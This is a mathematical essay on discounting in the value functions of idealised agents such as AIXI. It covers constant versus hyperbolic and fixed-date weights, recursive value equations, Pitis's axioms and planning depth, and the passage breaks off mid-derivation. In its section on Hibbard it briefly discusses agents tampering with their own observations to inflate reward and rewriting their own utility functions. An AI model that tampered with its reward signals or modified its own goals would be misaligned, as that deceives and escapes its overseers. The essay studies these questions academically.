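# Constant Discounting in Recursive Values for Agents, and What Changes Under Hyperbolic and General Discount Functions

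## Background on agents, policies and discounting

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people save and borrow, and computer scientists use it to define what a program should aim for when it acts over a long or endless future. Both fields usually multiply the weight by a fixed factor for each further step of delay, and this is so common that many definitions build it in. A fixed factor makes the value of a course of action easy to write down and calculate. It is also a stated assumption in a proof that a rational agent able to rewrite itself will not do so, and it is not obvious how much of the proof depends on it.

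### The agent and its environment

In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns. At each time step, the agent chooses an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

Policies take the whole history as input because the reward for an action can depend on what happened earlier. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the example of an agent that eats either pizza or pasta each evening. It prefers pizza but dislikes having the same food twice in a row, so the reward for pizza tonight depends on what it ate last night. A policy based only on tonight's menu could not account for this.

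Rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is mostly a convention, since any bounded range of rewards can be scaled and shifted to fit, as Hutter (2006) noted in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. Some authors replace the reward with a utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history. Hibbard (2012) does this in *Model-based Utility Functions* and treats reward as the special case in which a history's utility is its latest reward.

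The environment may be random, so a model of it gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history and action. Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the probability of that history under a given policy. The expected reward at a step is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected reward of 0.3.

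These probabilities can be the agent's own beliefs, spread over many candidate environments, rather than the true probabilities. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, uses such beliefs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes it as the best policy in a weighted mixture of environments.

The value of a policy is the expected weighted sum of future rewards, seen from a stated date. Write $k$ for that date (the evaluation date), $h$ for the history up to it, $\pi$ for the policy, and $w(k,t)$ for the weight that a reward on date $t$ gets when the agent evaluates it on date $k$. Then

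$$V_k^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{t=k}^{\infty} w(k,t)\,\mathbb{E}[\,r_t \mid h, \pi\,].$$

If the expected rewards are 0.3 today, 1 tomorrow and nothing afterwards, and the weights on today and tomorrow are 1 and 0.9, the value is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. We write the weight $w(k,t)$ with two dates because the difference between them matters a great deal later, although many textbooks use only one.

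### Why an endless sum needs weights

Adding up rewards without weights works for an agent with a known, finite lifespan, but it often fails for an agent with no last step. For example, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 1 at every second step both have an infinite total, so we cannot rank them by their totals.

Averages do somewhat better, but there may be no long-run average to maximise. Suppose the rewards come in runs that double in length: 1 once, 0 twice, 1 four times, 0 eight times, and so on. The running average then keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds without converging.

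Hutter gives a worse case, in which laziness is optimal. The agent receives nothing until it first takes a certain action, and taking it at step $k$ gives a single reward of $(k-1)/k$. This reward increases with $k$, so with a lifespan of $m$ steps the best policy waits until step $m$. As the lifespan grows, so does the wait, and in the limit the agent waits forever and receives nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked. Weights prevent this. If each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9, then acting at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 is worth 0.45, 0.54, 0.547 and 0.525 as seen from step 1, so the agent acts at step 4.

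One can avoid weights by requiring the environment's expected rewards to shrink over time, so that their plain sum stays finite. Lattimore and Hutter credit this approach to earlier work by Shane Legg and Hutter. It allows richer preferences about timing than any list of weights can express, but whoever builds the agent can no longer directly set how far ahead it looks.

Discounting keeps sums of rewards finite, but it can also account for the risk of death or for interest. Suppose an agent survives each step with probability 0.9 and cares about nothing after its death. The probability that it is alive to receive a reward $n$ steps away is $0.9^n$, the same weight that a discount factor of 0.9 per step gives. Interest leads to the same formula. If a unit of money grows by a fraction $\rho$ per step, a unit that arrives $n$ steps from now is worth $(1/(1+\rho))^n$ today. A discount factor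 of 0.9 corresponds to interest of about 11.1% per step.

People also discount out of impatience, which *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) distinguishes from other reasons for discounting. The paper uses "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including the risk that it never comes, and "time preference" only for the preference for having utility sooner. The Scottish economist John Rae had already listed both kinds of motive in 1834. He thought that sailors and soldiers spend freely because their lives are uncertain, and that an immediate pleasure excites people in a way that a distant one does not. The philosopher Derek Parfit later defended caring less about one's own future, on the ground that one's later self will share fewer of one's present hopes and plans.

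These reasons do not all support the same weights. A steady risk of death or a steady interest rate gives a constant discount factor per step. Excitement at a nearby pleasure suggests, if anything, weights that drop steeply at first and more gently later. Parfit's argument does not require the link between present and future selves to weaken at a constant rate.

The formula that merged all of this into one number comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. His discounted utility model, which he set out in a five-page article in 1937, values a stream of consumption as

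$$U_t = \sum_{n=0}^{T-t} \left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^{n} u(c_{t+n}),$$

where $u(c_{t+n})$ is the utility of what the person consumes $n$ periods from now, $T$ is the last period, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. It would be a mistake to read the article as a theory of how people ought to treat the future. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson's aim was to measure utility, and that he brought in choices over time because they force a person to compare differences in utility. He took the rate to be constant for simplicity, and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the model anyway. Frederick and colleagues put this down largely to its simplicity and its likeness to the compound interest formula, helped along in 1960 when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from a set of plausible-looking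 axioms.

### Three discount functions

A discount function is the list of weights given to rewards at different times. Three of them come up again and again.

Constant discounting, also called geometric or exponential discounting, gives a reward $n$ steps away the weight $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight $1/(1+\kappa n)$, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the agent more short-sighted. Constant-horizon discounting gives full weight to every reward fewer than $H$ steps away and no weight to later rewards.

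| Discount function | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.349 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.714 | 0.333 |
| Constant horizon, H = 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are nearly equal at a delay of ten steps, but their weights fall at different rates. Under constant discounting, each weight is 0.9 times the one before it, at every delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first step multiplies the weight by 0.833, the second by 0.857, and the step from delay 10 to delay 11 by 0.938. The hyperbolic agent is therefore more impatient than the constant one about the next few steps and more patient about distant ones. By a delay of fifty steps, the constant weight has fallen to about 0.005, while the hyperbolic weight is still 0.091.

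Psychologists proposed hyperbolic forms to fit how people and animals behave. In a 1981 study that Frederick and colleagues review, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in one month, one year or ten years in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. A hyperbola predicts that rates fall with delay in this way. But Daniel Read (2001) measured rates over three successive eight-month periods and found them about equal, while the rate over the whole two years was lower than the three combined. Read argues that people discount more in total when an interval is split into parts, and that the falling rates come from the length of the interval rather than how far away it is. This dispute matters little for the theory of agents, where the hyperbola is useful because it is a simple, familiar discount function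 whose factor changes from step to step.

Constant horizons have a more practical origin. A chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead is, in effect, using one.

### Sliding and fixed-date discounting

A list of weights does not yet say how an agent should value anything, because one can read the same list in two ways.

Under sliding discounting, the weight depends only on the delay from the present, so $w(k,t) = d_{t-k}$, where $d_0, d_1, d_2, \ldots$ is the list of discount weights. Each time the agent evaluates its future, it gives the current step weight $d_0$. Under fixed-date discounting, the weight depends only on the date of the reward, so $w(k,t) = d_t$ for every evaluation date $k$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses fixed-date discounting.

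On date 0, both readings of the hyperbolic list with κ = 0.2 give the reward on date 10 a weight of 0.333 and the reward on date 11 a weight of 0.313, so the later reward counts 0.938 times as much as the earlier one. We next compare the readings ten steps later, on date 10.

| List and reading | Weights on dates 10 and 11, seen from date 10 | Ratio seen from date 0 | Ratio seen from date 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
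| Hyperbolic, sliding | 1 and 0.833 | 0.938 | 0.833 |
| Hyperbolic, fixed-date | 0.333 and 0.313 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Constant, sliding | 1 and 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Constant, fixed-date | 0.349 and 0.314 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

An agent's choice of policy can change when the ratio between its weights on two dates changes, but not when all its weights are multiplied by the same positive number. It therefore makes no difference that the fixed-date weights have become small by date 10. Under the sliding reading, however, the agent at date 10 is less willing to wait until date 11 than it was ten steps earlier. This threatens time consistency, the property that a plan which is best now still looks best when its later steps come due.

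With constant discounting, the two readings differ only in scale. Samuelson observed in 1937, in a passage that Fievet quotes, that his results stay the same whether a person discounts from the start of the period or from each passing moment. A reader who has met only constant discounting has therefore never had to ask which reading an author intends, and may overlook the question when discounting is not constant.

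The two readings can differ greatly for a cut-off list, such as five weights of 1 followed by zeros. If the list slides with the current date, the agent has a constant horizon of five steps, so on date 4 it cares about dates 4 to 8. If the weights are tied to fixed dates, the agent has a fixed lifetime, so on date 4 it cares only about that date, and from date 5 on it cares about nothing.

Fixed-date discounting also has a drawback. It fixes one date as the start of the list, so the agent's patience depends on its age unless the discounting is constant. With the hyperbolic list, the factor for the next step rises from 0.833 on date 0 to 0.938 on date 10 and 0.991 on date 100. Hutter finds this growing farsightedness rather attractive, and remarks that people of age $k$ seldom plan for more than about the next $k$ years.

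This pattern is correct for an agent that discounts only because it may die and that faces a constant risk of unknown size. Under one standard prior over the risk, its chance of surviving $n$ steps is exactly $1/(1+\kappa n)$. If it is still alive at date 10, it has learned that the risk is probably low, and it now puts its chance of surviving one more step at 0.938, which is the fixed-date figure. If it went back to 0.833, it would be ignoring the evidence of its own survival.

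Constant discounting requires the per-step discount factor to be the same at every delay and on every evaluation date. These are separate conditions. Frederick and colleagues point out that a person could discount at one constant rate today and a different constant rate tomorrow. Each day's discount weights would then be geometric, but the person's preferences could still shift from one day to the next.

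### Hibbard's constant factor

Self-modification is an action that changes the policy, utility function or discounting that the agent will use later. In Hibbard's model, a policy returns, for each history, the next action and the policy that the agent will use after that action.

Hibbard started from the problem of self-delusion, in which an agent tampers with its own observations so that its reward looks high. He proposed utility functions meant to remove the incentive to do this, then asked whether an agent might rewrite its utility function and bring the problem back. Until then, his framework uses a general discount function $w$, which need only have a finite sum. This condition excludes plain hyperbolic weights, which sum to infinity. The weight depends on the distance from the evaluation date, and the agent moves that date forward at every step, so $w$ is sliding. Of the four types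 of agent that Hibbard takes from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, only the goal-seeking agent discounts by a constant factor, with weights $2^{-t}$. The reinforcement-learning and prediction-seeking agents have constant horizons, and the knowledge-seeking agent puts all its weight on a single delay.

To analyze self-modification, Hibbard replaces $w$ with a constant $\gamma$. He says the analysis works best with simple recursive expressions for policies and their values, which require a constant factor at each time step. He then proves that the agent will not modify itself, assuming that $\gamma$ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

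His reason for using a constant factor concerns the form of the equations. It does not show whether the result depends on that factor, or whether an agent with a different list of weights would have grounds to rewrite itself.

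## Writing the value of a policy as a recursion

A recursion defines a policy's value today in terms of its value at a later step, so a short equation replaces an infinite sum. Hibbard is right that a simple recursion requires a constant discount factor if two conditions hold: the weights depend only on the delay from the current date, and the value inside the equation is the one the agent will calculate at the next step. Without those conditions, recursions exist for many other discount functions.

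### From the sum to the one-step rule

Take a known stream of rewards and a constant factor $\gamma$. The value at date $k$ is

$$V_k = r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$$

Every term after the first contains $\gamma$, so we can take it outside a bracket:

$$V_k = r_k + \gamma\,(r_{k+1} + \gamma r_{k+2} + \dots) = r_k + \gamma V_{k+1}.$$

The bracket is exactly the sum that the agent would write down at date $k+1$, with a weight of 1 on that date's reward.

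If the future is uncertain, the agent does not yet know which history it will be in at the next step, so it averages over the possibilities. Write $h'$ for the history one step after $h$. Then

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma V^{\pi}(h') \mid h, \pi\,].$$

This works because one can average in stages, first over everything that may follow $h'$ and then over $h'$ itself. The same formula applies on every date, so the value no longer needs a label for the evaluation date. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses this recursion as its standard definition and splits it into two parts. The Q-value of an action is the expected utility of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the V-value of the resulting history. The V-value of a history is the Q-value of the action that the policy chooses there.

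Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, today's reward is 0.2, and tomorrow the agent will be in a history worth either 2 or 1, with equal probability. Today's value is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.55. The agent can calculate this without knowing which rewards make up the 2 and the 1, or when they arrive.

### Why sliding weights must then be geometric

This last property is very restrictive. Let $d_0 = 1, d_1, d_2, \dots$ be any list of sliding weights, and suppose that some constant $c$ satisfies $V_k = r_k + cV_{k+1}$ for every stream of rewards. Consider the stream whose only reward is a 1 on date $k+n+1$. At date $k$ this reward is $n+1$ steps away, so the stream is worth $d_{n+1}$. At date $k+1$ it is $n$ steps away, so the stream is worth $d_n$. The reward on date $k$ itself is 0. The rule therefore gives

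$$d_{n+1} = c\,d_n$$

for every $n$, and so $d_n = c^n$. The weights are geometric, and $c$ is the discount factor.

Making today's value some other function of today's reward and tomorrow's value does not avoid this. A stream that pays $d_n$ on date $k+1$ and a stream that pays 1 on date $k+1+n$ are both worth $d_n$ on date $k+1$. Neither pays anything on date $k$, so any such function must give them the same value on that date. Their actual values on date $k$ are $d_1 d_n$ and $d_{n+1}$, which are equal for every $n$ only if each weight is $d_1$ times the one before it.

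Hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1 has the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A reward of 1/2 on date 1 and a reward of 1 on date 2 are both worth 1/2 from date 1. From date 0, however, the first is worth 1/4 and the second 1/3. A hyperbolic agent therefore cannot calculate what future rewards are worth today from their value tomorrow alone, because it also needs to know when they arrive.

Lattimore and Hutter derive the same geometric list by requiring instead that the agent's plans stay stable, and they credit the economist R. H. Strotz with the original result.

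### Recursions that do without a constant factor

Hibbard's own framework contains a recursion for general weights. For an agent that evaluates its future from date $t$, it gives a history $h$ of length $|h|$ the value

$$v_t(h) = w(|h|-t)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha),$$

where $u(h)$ is the utility of the history and $v_t(ha)$ is the average of $v_t$ over the observations that may follow action $a$. This works for any weights with a finite sum. Each utility enters with its own weight, and the later value then needs no discount factor in front of it. The equation can do this because the evaluation date $t$ is the same on both sides.

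However, $v_t$ values later events only from the standpoint of the agent at date $t$. Suppose that on date 1 an agent can take a reward of 0.6 or wait for a reward of 1 on date 2, and that it discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1. From date 0, taking the reward is worth 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 and waiting is worth 1/3, so the maximum inside $v_0$ selects waiting. From date 1, taking the reward is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.5. The recursion correctly values the plan to wait, but the agent will abandon that plan if it re-evaluates its future on date 1, as Hibbard's agent does at every step.

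For self-modification, Hibbard switches to

$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\,v(\pi', ha'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that policy $\pi$ chooses after $h$, and $\pi'$ is the policy that it hands over to. The evaluation date has gone. The inner value $v(\pi', ha')$ now has two uses: today's agent counts it towards the worth of its choice, and the later agent compares policies by the same function. Hibbard could have kept the date and written $v_t(\pi,h) = w(|h|-t)\,u(h) + v_t(\pi',ha')$, which is just as recursive and allows any summable weights. He would have lost only the second use of the inner value.

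Fixed-date discounting keeps both uses without a constant factor. With the weight $d_t$ tied to date $t$, the value on date $k$ is $d_k r_k + d_{k+1} r_{k+1} + \dots$. Dividing by the current weight $d_k$ (assuming it is positive) and calling the result $U_k$ gives

$$U_k = r_k + \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}\,U_{k+1}.$$

This is the one-step rule with a factor that varies by date. For the list 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The inner value is the one the agent will use on the next date, since the agent's relative weights on later dates never change. But the agent has to keep track of the date, because the same prospects can have different values on date 0 and date 100.

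Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, divide by the total remaining weight instead of the current one. Write $D_k$ for the sum $d_k + d_{k+1} + \dots$, which must be finite. Their recursion for the value $W_k$, with the averages over observations left out, is

$$W_k = \frac{d_k}{D_k}\,r_k + \frac{D_{k+1}}{D_k}\,W_{k+1}.$$

The two fractions add up to 1, so the value is a weighted average of the current reward and the next value, and it stays between 0 and 1. For example, if the weights are $d_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, starting from date 1, then $D_t = 1/t$. On date 1 the current reward and the next value count equally. On date 9 the current reward counts for a tenth and the next value for nine tenths. Under constant discounting the fractions are $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ on every date.

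Leike and Hutter preferred a recursion because it counts rewards from histories that end, a reason unrelated to constant discounting. AIXI's beliefs include environments that may stop producing observations. The older definition of its value adds up rewards over histories of length $m$ and then lets $m$ grow without limit, which leaves out every history that ends. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and lets the environment continue forever with no further reward. Under the older definition, the first action has a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second. The recursion counts each reward at the step where it arrives, so it gives the first action the higher value.

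The recursion also makes the agent easier to approximate. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any fixed margin of error, some program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal action, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Under the older definition, no program can do even this for some versions of AIXI and some margins of error. Both results cover a wide class of summable discount functions.

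### Weights on the total values of later selves

We can also keep the weights sliding and still put the later agents' own values inside the recursion, provided that we include the values at all later dates:

$$V_k = r_k + a_1 V_{k+1} + a_2 V_{k+2} + a_3 V_{k+3} + \dots$$

Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, interpret this equation as altruism between a person's selves at different dates. The weight $a_n$ is how much today's self cares about the total welfare of the self $n$ steps away, including that self's own concern for the selves after it. The paper proves that every list of sliding weights corresponds to exactly one list of altruistic weights $a_n$.

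To find these weights, consider a reward $n$ steps away, which must count $d_n$ in total today. The self one step ahead gives it the weight $d_{n-1}$, the self two steps ahead gives it $d_{n-2}$, and the self who receives it gives it 1. Therefore

$$d_n = a_1 d_{n-1} + a_2 d_{n-2} + \dots + a_{n-1} d_1 + a_n,$$

and we can solve for $a_1$, then $a_2$, and so on.

Under constant discounting, $a_1 = \gamma$ and $a_2 = \gamma^2 - \gamma \times \gamma = 0$, and all later weights are 0 as well. This is the one-step rule again. Today's self cares directly about the next self only, and about more distant selves because the next self does. For hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1, the first three weights are

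- $a_1 = 1/2$
- $a_2 = 1/3 - (1/2)(1/2) = 1/12$
- $a_3 = 1/4 - (1/2)(1/3) - (1/12)(1/2) = 1/24$

and the fourth is 19/720, or about 0.026. The weights never reach 0, so no finite number of later values is enough to calculate today's value for every stream of rewards.

These weights explain the disagreement over whether to wait on date 1. Waiting gives the date-1 self a total value of 1/2 and the date-2 self a total value of 1, so waiting is worth (1/2)(1/2) + (1/12)(1) = 1/3 on date 0. Taking the 0.6 gives the date-1 self 0.6 and the date-2 self nothing, which is worth 0.3 on date 0. If the date-0 self cared directly about only the date-1 self, it would prefer to take the 0.6, as the date-1 self does. The weight of 1/12 that it places directly on the date-2 self reverses this preference. A constant discounter places no direct weight on the date-2 self, so it has no reason to overrule the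 date-1 self.

The weights $a_n$ can also be negative, which Sáez-Martí and Weibull call spite. They prove that no $a_n$ is negative if the step-to-step factor $d_n/d_{n-1}$ stays the same or rises with delay, as it does under constant and hyperbolic discounting. But $d_n = 1/(1+n^2)$ gives $a_2 = 1/5 - 1/4 = -1/20$. A constant horizon of five steps gives $a_1 = 1$, $a_5 = -1$ and $a_6 = 1$, with more nonzero weights after that. Here $a_5$ is negative because tomorrow's self counts a reward five steps from today and today's self does not, so today's self has to subtract it.

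Sáez-Martí and Weibull argue that a rational, forward-looking person should respect the preferences of later selves, and they treat negative weights as pathological in ordinary consumption decisions. If accepted, this argument counts against constant horizons but not against hyperbolic discounting. It does not single out constant discounting either, and it does not guarantee that the selves agree, as the choice between 0.6 and 1 shows. Even geometric weights on the totals of later selves do not give geometric weights on rewards. For example, if $a_n = 0.4^n$, the reward weights are 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

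### Putting values on one scale

Rescaling all the weights does not affect an agent's choices, so we can pick any convenient scale. But the scale does affect the factor in the recursion. The table shows three scales for the weights $1/(t(t+1))$.

| Scale | Recursion | Factor on next value, date 1 | Factor on next value, date 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | $V_t = d_t r_t + V_{t+1}$ | 1 | 1 |
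| Divide by current weight | $U_t = r_t + (d_{t+1}/d_t)\,U_{t+1}$ | 0.333 | 0.818 |
| Divide by remaining weight | $W_t = (d_t/D_t)\,r_t + (D_{t+1}/D_t)\,W_{t+1}$ | 0.500 | 0.900 |

All three scales rank policies identically on any given date. In the first row, the discounting is in the weight on the reward, so a factor of 1 does not mean that the agent is perfectly patient. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, uses the third scale but omits the division from most formulas to reduce clutter. This is harmless when comparing policies on one date, but combining an undivided value with a factor from another row is a mistake.

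Scale matters more when comparing values on different dates. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from date 50 on. Its value on date 50 is 10 if the weights restart at 1, but only about 0.05 if they count from date 0. Both figures are correct, but the first is in units of reward on date 50 and the second is in units of reward on date 0. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) restart the weights so that values can stay high throughout the history. They want to measure how much an agent loses through its mistakes after it has run for a long time, and every late loss would look small if the weights counted from date 0.

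Values under different discount factors are harder to compare. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted sum is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a factor of 0.9 and 100 for a factor of 0.99. A value of 9 is therefore close to the maximum under a factor of 0.9 but far below it under 0.99. Tětek and colleagues call such values incomparable and say that one should judge a loss relative to this maximum or to the most the agent could attain in its situation.

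Dividing by the maximum puts both values between 0 and 1, but the two agents still weight future rewards differently. A reward of 1 at each of the next ten steps, followed by nothing, scores 0.65 under a factor of 0.9 and 0.096 under a factor of 0.99. This matters for an agent that can change its own discount factor. Before dividing, an agent that expects a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 5 under the first factor and 50 under the second. If it compared these two numbers, it would conclude that switching to 0.99 makes it ten times better off, even though its rewards would be the same. To compare the options properly, it has to value both with the same set of weights.

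### Whether rationality requires a fixed factor

So far the weights have depended only on dates and delays. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) derives the form of discounting from axioms of rational choice and finds that the factor can also depend on the agent's situation and action.

The setting uses states. A state is a summary of the history, and the agent's preferences may depend on the past only through it. If a proposed set of states is too coarse for this, Pitis refines it, so that two histories share a state only if the agent would rank all policies in the same way after both. The agent has preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, and over lotteries that give prospects with stated probabilities. There are seven axioms:

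1. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it does not also prefer the second to the first.
2. If it does not prefer A to B, and does not prefer B to C, then it does not prefer A to C.
3. Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion does not change which of them it prefers.
4. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of them is worse.
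5. It is indifferent between two policies that would produce the same behaviour and events from its starting state.
6. It ranks the policies for later steps in the same way before and after it takes an action.
7. Following a policy for $n$ steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of never switching, as $n$ grows.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and they imply that the agent ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function $U$. Now fix a state $s$ and an action $a$. Before acting, the agent can rank all the policies $\Pi$ that it might follow afterwards. After acting, it can rank them again from the next state $s'$ (or from the lottery over next states, if the outcome is random). Axiom 6 says that these two rankings agree, and the policies include ones that randomise. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries in the same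 way can differ only in their zero point and their unit, so

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[\,U(s',\Pi)\,].$$

Here $a\Pi$ means taking action $a$ and then following $\Pi$. The change of zero point, $R(s,a)$, serves as the reward, and the change of unit, $\Gamma(s,a)$, which must be positive, serves as the discount factor.

The axioms do not require the change of unit to be the same for every action. Suppose two later policies differ in expected utility by 10 after the agent has acted. With a fixed factor of 0.9, they must differ by 9 before it acts, whatever the action. Pitis's axioms allow a difference of 9 for one action, 5 for another and 11 for a third. This does not contradict the proof that sliding weights must be geometric, because that proof assumed weights depend only on delay. In Pitis's equation, the weight on a reward is the product of the factors for all the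 actions before it, so two rewards at the same delay can have different weights.

The axioms still exclude sliding hyperbolic discounting, which violates axiom 6, as in the choice between a reward of 0.6 on date 1 and a reward of 1 on date 2. Fixed-date weights satisfy the axioms if they are positive and summable and the state includes the date.

Pitis's main example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying on the low, middle and high paths has utilities of 100, 0 and 50, respectively. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that involve jumps. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, rewards that match the utilities of the high path and these four routes give the low and middle paths values of −30 and −20 instead of 100 and 0, which reverses their order. Pitis shows that this happens for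 every fixed factor below 1, although the original utilities satisfy all seven axioms.

The example shows that the axioms allow these utilities, but it gives no reason why anyone would hold them, so how much it proves depends on whether we accept them as reasonable. A defender of a fixed discount factor could reply that one step is the same delay whichever action the agent takes, and that any other difference between actions belongs in the rewards or the probabilities. This reply requires a further axiom and steps of equal length. Pitis notes that the factor depends on how one divides up time, just as annual interest rates are larger than monthly ones. If one action takes a month and another takes a year, they should have different factors even for an agent that discounts calendar time at a constant rate.

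Another objection is to comparing prospects that start from different states. Pitis concedes that an agent only ever chooses between prospects that start from its current state, and so has the agent's designer compare starting states from behind a "veil of ignorance". Without such comparisons, part of the variation in $\Gamma$ would only reflect how each state's utilities are scaled. In an environment without chance, we could double every utility in one state, halve the factor on actions that lead into it from other states, and double the reward and the factor on actions that lead from it to other states, all without changing any choice. Rescaling cannot remove all the variation, however, because it doesn't change the factor on an action that leads straight back to the same state.

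Researchers also disagree about whether the factor can exceed 1. Pitis discusses earlier work by Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein, who derived similar recursions but concluded that it cannot. They assume that every endless sequence of states and actions has a utility, and that these utilities are bounded. Suppose that some action had a factor of 1.1. Its reward would have to be 0, since otherwise repeating it forever would have no finite utility. Putting this action ten times in front of a sequence with a utility of 1 would raise the utility to about 2.6, and a hundred times would raise it to about 13,800. With enough repetitions, the utility would exceed any bound. Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about sequences that cannot occur, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same pawn move forever. If the environment does not allow the agent to repeat the action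 indefinitely, the argument fails. Axiom 7 still requires discounting in the long run. Even if Meyer and Epstein are right, their argument caps the factor at 1 but does not make it constant.

The best case for a fixed factor is practical. Pitis proves that value functions with a fixed factor below 1 satisfy all seven axioms, so using one is not irrational. Pitis also proves that, if an optimal policy exists, then for any $\gamma$ from 0 up to but not including 1 there is exactly one reward function that reproduces the optimal utilities:

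$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\,U^*(s')\,],$$

where $U^*$ is the utility of acting optimally from then on. If an action has an optimal utility of 10 and leads to a state with an optimal utility of 12, its reward is −0.8 for $\gamma = 0.9$, 4 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0$. All three versions recommend the same behaviour. This also means that optimal behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's discount factor.

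But computing these rewards requires knowing $U^*$, which means having already solved the planning problem. The rewards also guarantee correct values only for optimal behaviour. The value of any other policy can differ from its true utility, and two suboptimal policies can be ranked in the wrong order, as in the cliff example. Pitis considers this potentially serious, because an agent with a complicated goal may never find the optimal policy and will have to choose among suboptimal ones.

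## Bounding the value of the distant future

A recursion replaces an endless sum with a single step, but the agent still has to find the value at the next step, and then at the one after that. To get a number, it has to stop at some step and ignore all later rewards. The amount of value this can omit depends on the tail, which is the total weight on all rewards after a given step.

### The tail under constant discounting

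As noted earlier, rewards between 0 and 1 are worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ under a constant factor $\gamma$. This maximum is the sum $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, the value of a reward of 1 at every step. Removing the first $n$ rewards leaves the same sum multiplied by $\gamma^n$. The tail after $n$ steps is therefore

$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

Everitt and colleagues note that two infinite histories which agree on their first $n$ steps can differ in utility by at most this tail. They call this property continuity, and it limits what the agent can care about. Suppose we want a utility of 1 if the agent never presses a certain button and 0 if it ever does. A history in which the agent first presses the button at step $n$ can match one in which it never does for the first $n-1$ steps, yet their utilities differ by 1 however large $n$ is. The tail eventually falls below 1, so no discounted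 sum of bounded rewards can express this goal.

To find a planning depth, choose the largest acceptable error $\varepsilon$ and look for the first $n$ at which the tail is no larger:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{\ln \gamma}.$$

For an error of 0.1, this gives 44 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 688 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. The depth rises more than tenfold because the tail shrinks more slowly and starts from 100 instead of 10. An error of 0.1 is 1% of the maximum value at $\gamma = 0.9$ but 0.1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Kim and Lee remove this difference by dividing values by the maximum before defining the depth, which they call the effective horizon. On their scale, an error of 0.1 takes 22 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 230 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

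Rewards are never negative, so cutting off the sum can only lower a policy's computed value, and by no more than the tail. An agent that picks the policy with the highest cut-off value and follows it throughout therefore loses at most one tail compared with the best policy. If the agent instead plans again at every step to the same depth, it is in effect using a list of weights that ends in zeros, and it may depart from its earlier plan. Lattimore and Hutter show that this has little effect if the depth is large enough.

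A planning depth that is too small distorts the end of a plan first. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a simulated agent that looked ten steps ahead could stay with an instant reward or move off to collect a delayed one. One of its plans was to stay for one step, move off for six, and then choose the instant reward for the last three. The paper attributes those last three choices to the cut-off, because the next delayed reward lay beyond it.

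### Why repeated updating converges

We can also calculate values by starting with a guess for every history and improving all the guesses together. Each round replaces the guess for a history with the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected guess for the next history.

Suppose that two sets of guesses, $F$ and $G$, differ by at most $\Delta$ at any history. After one round the rewards cancel, and the difference is

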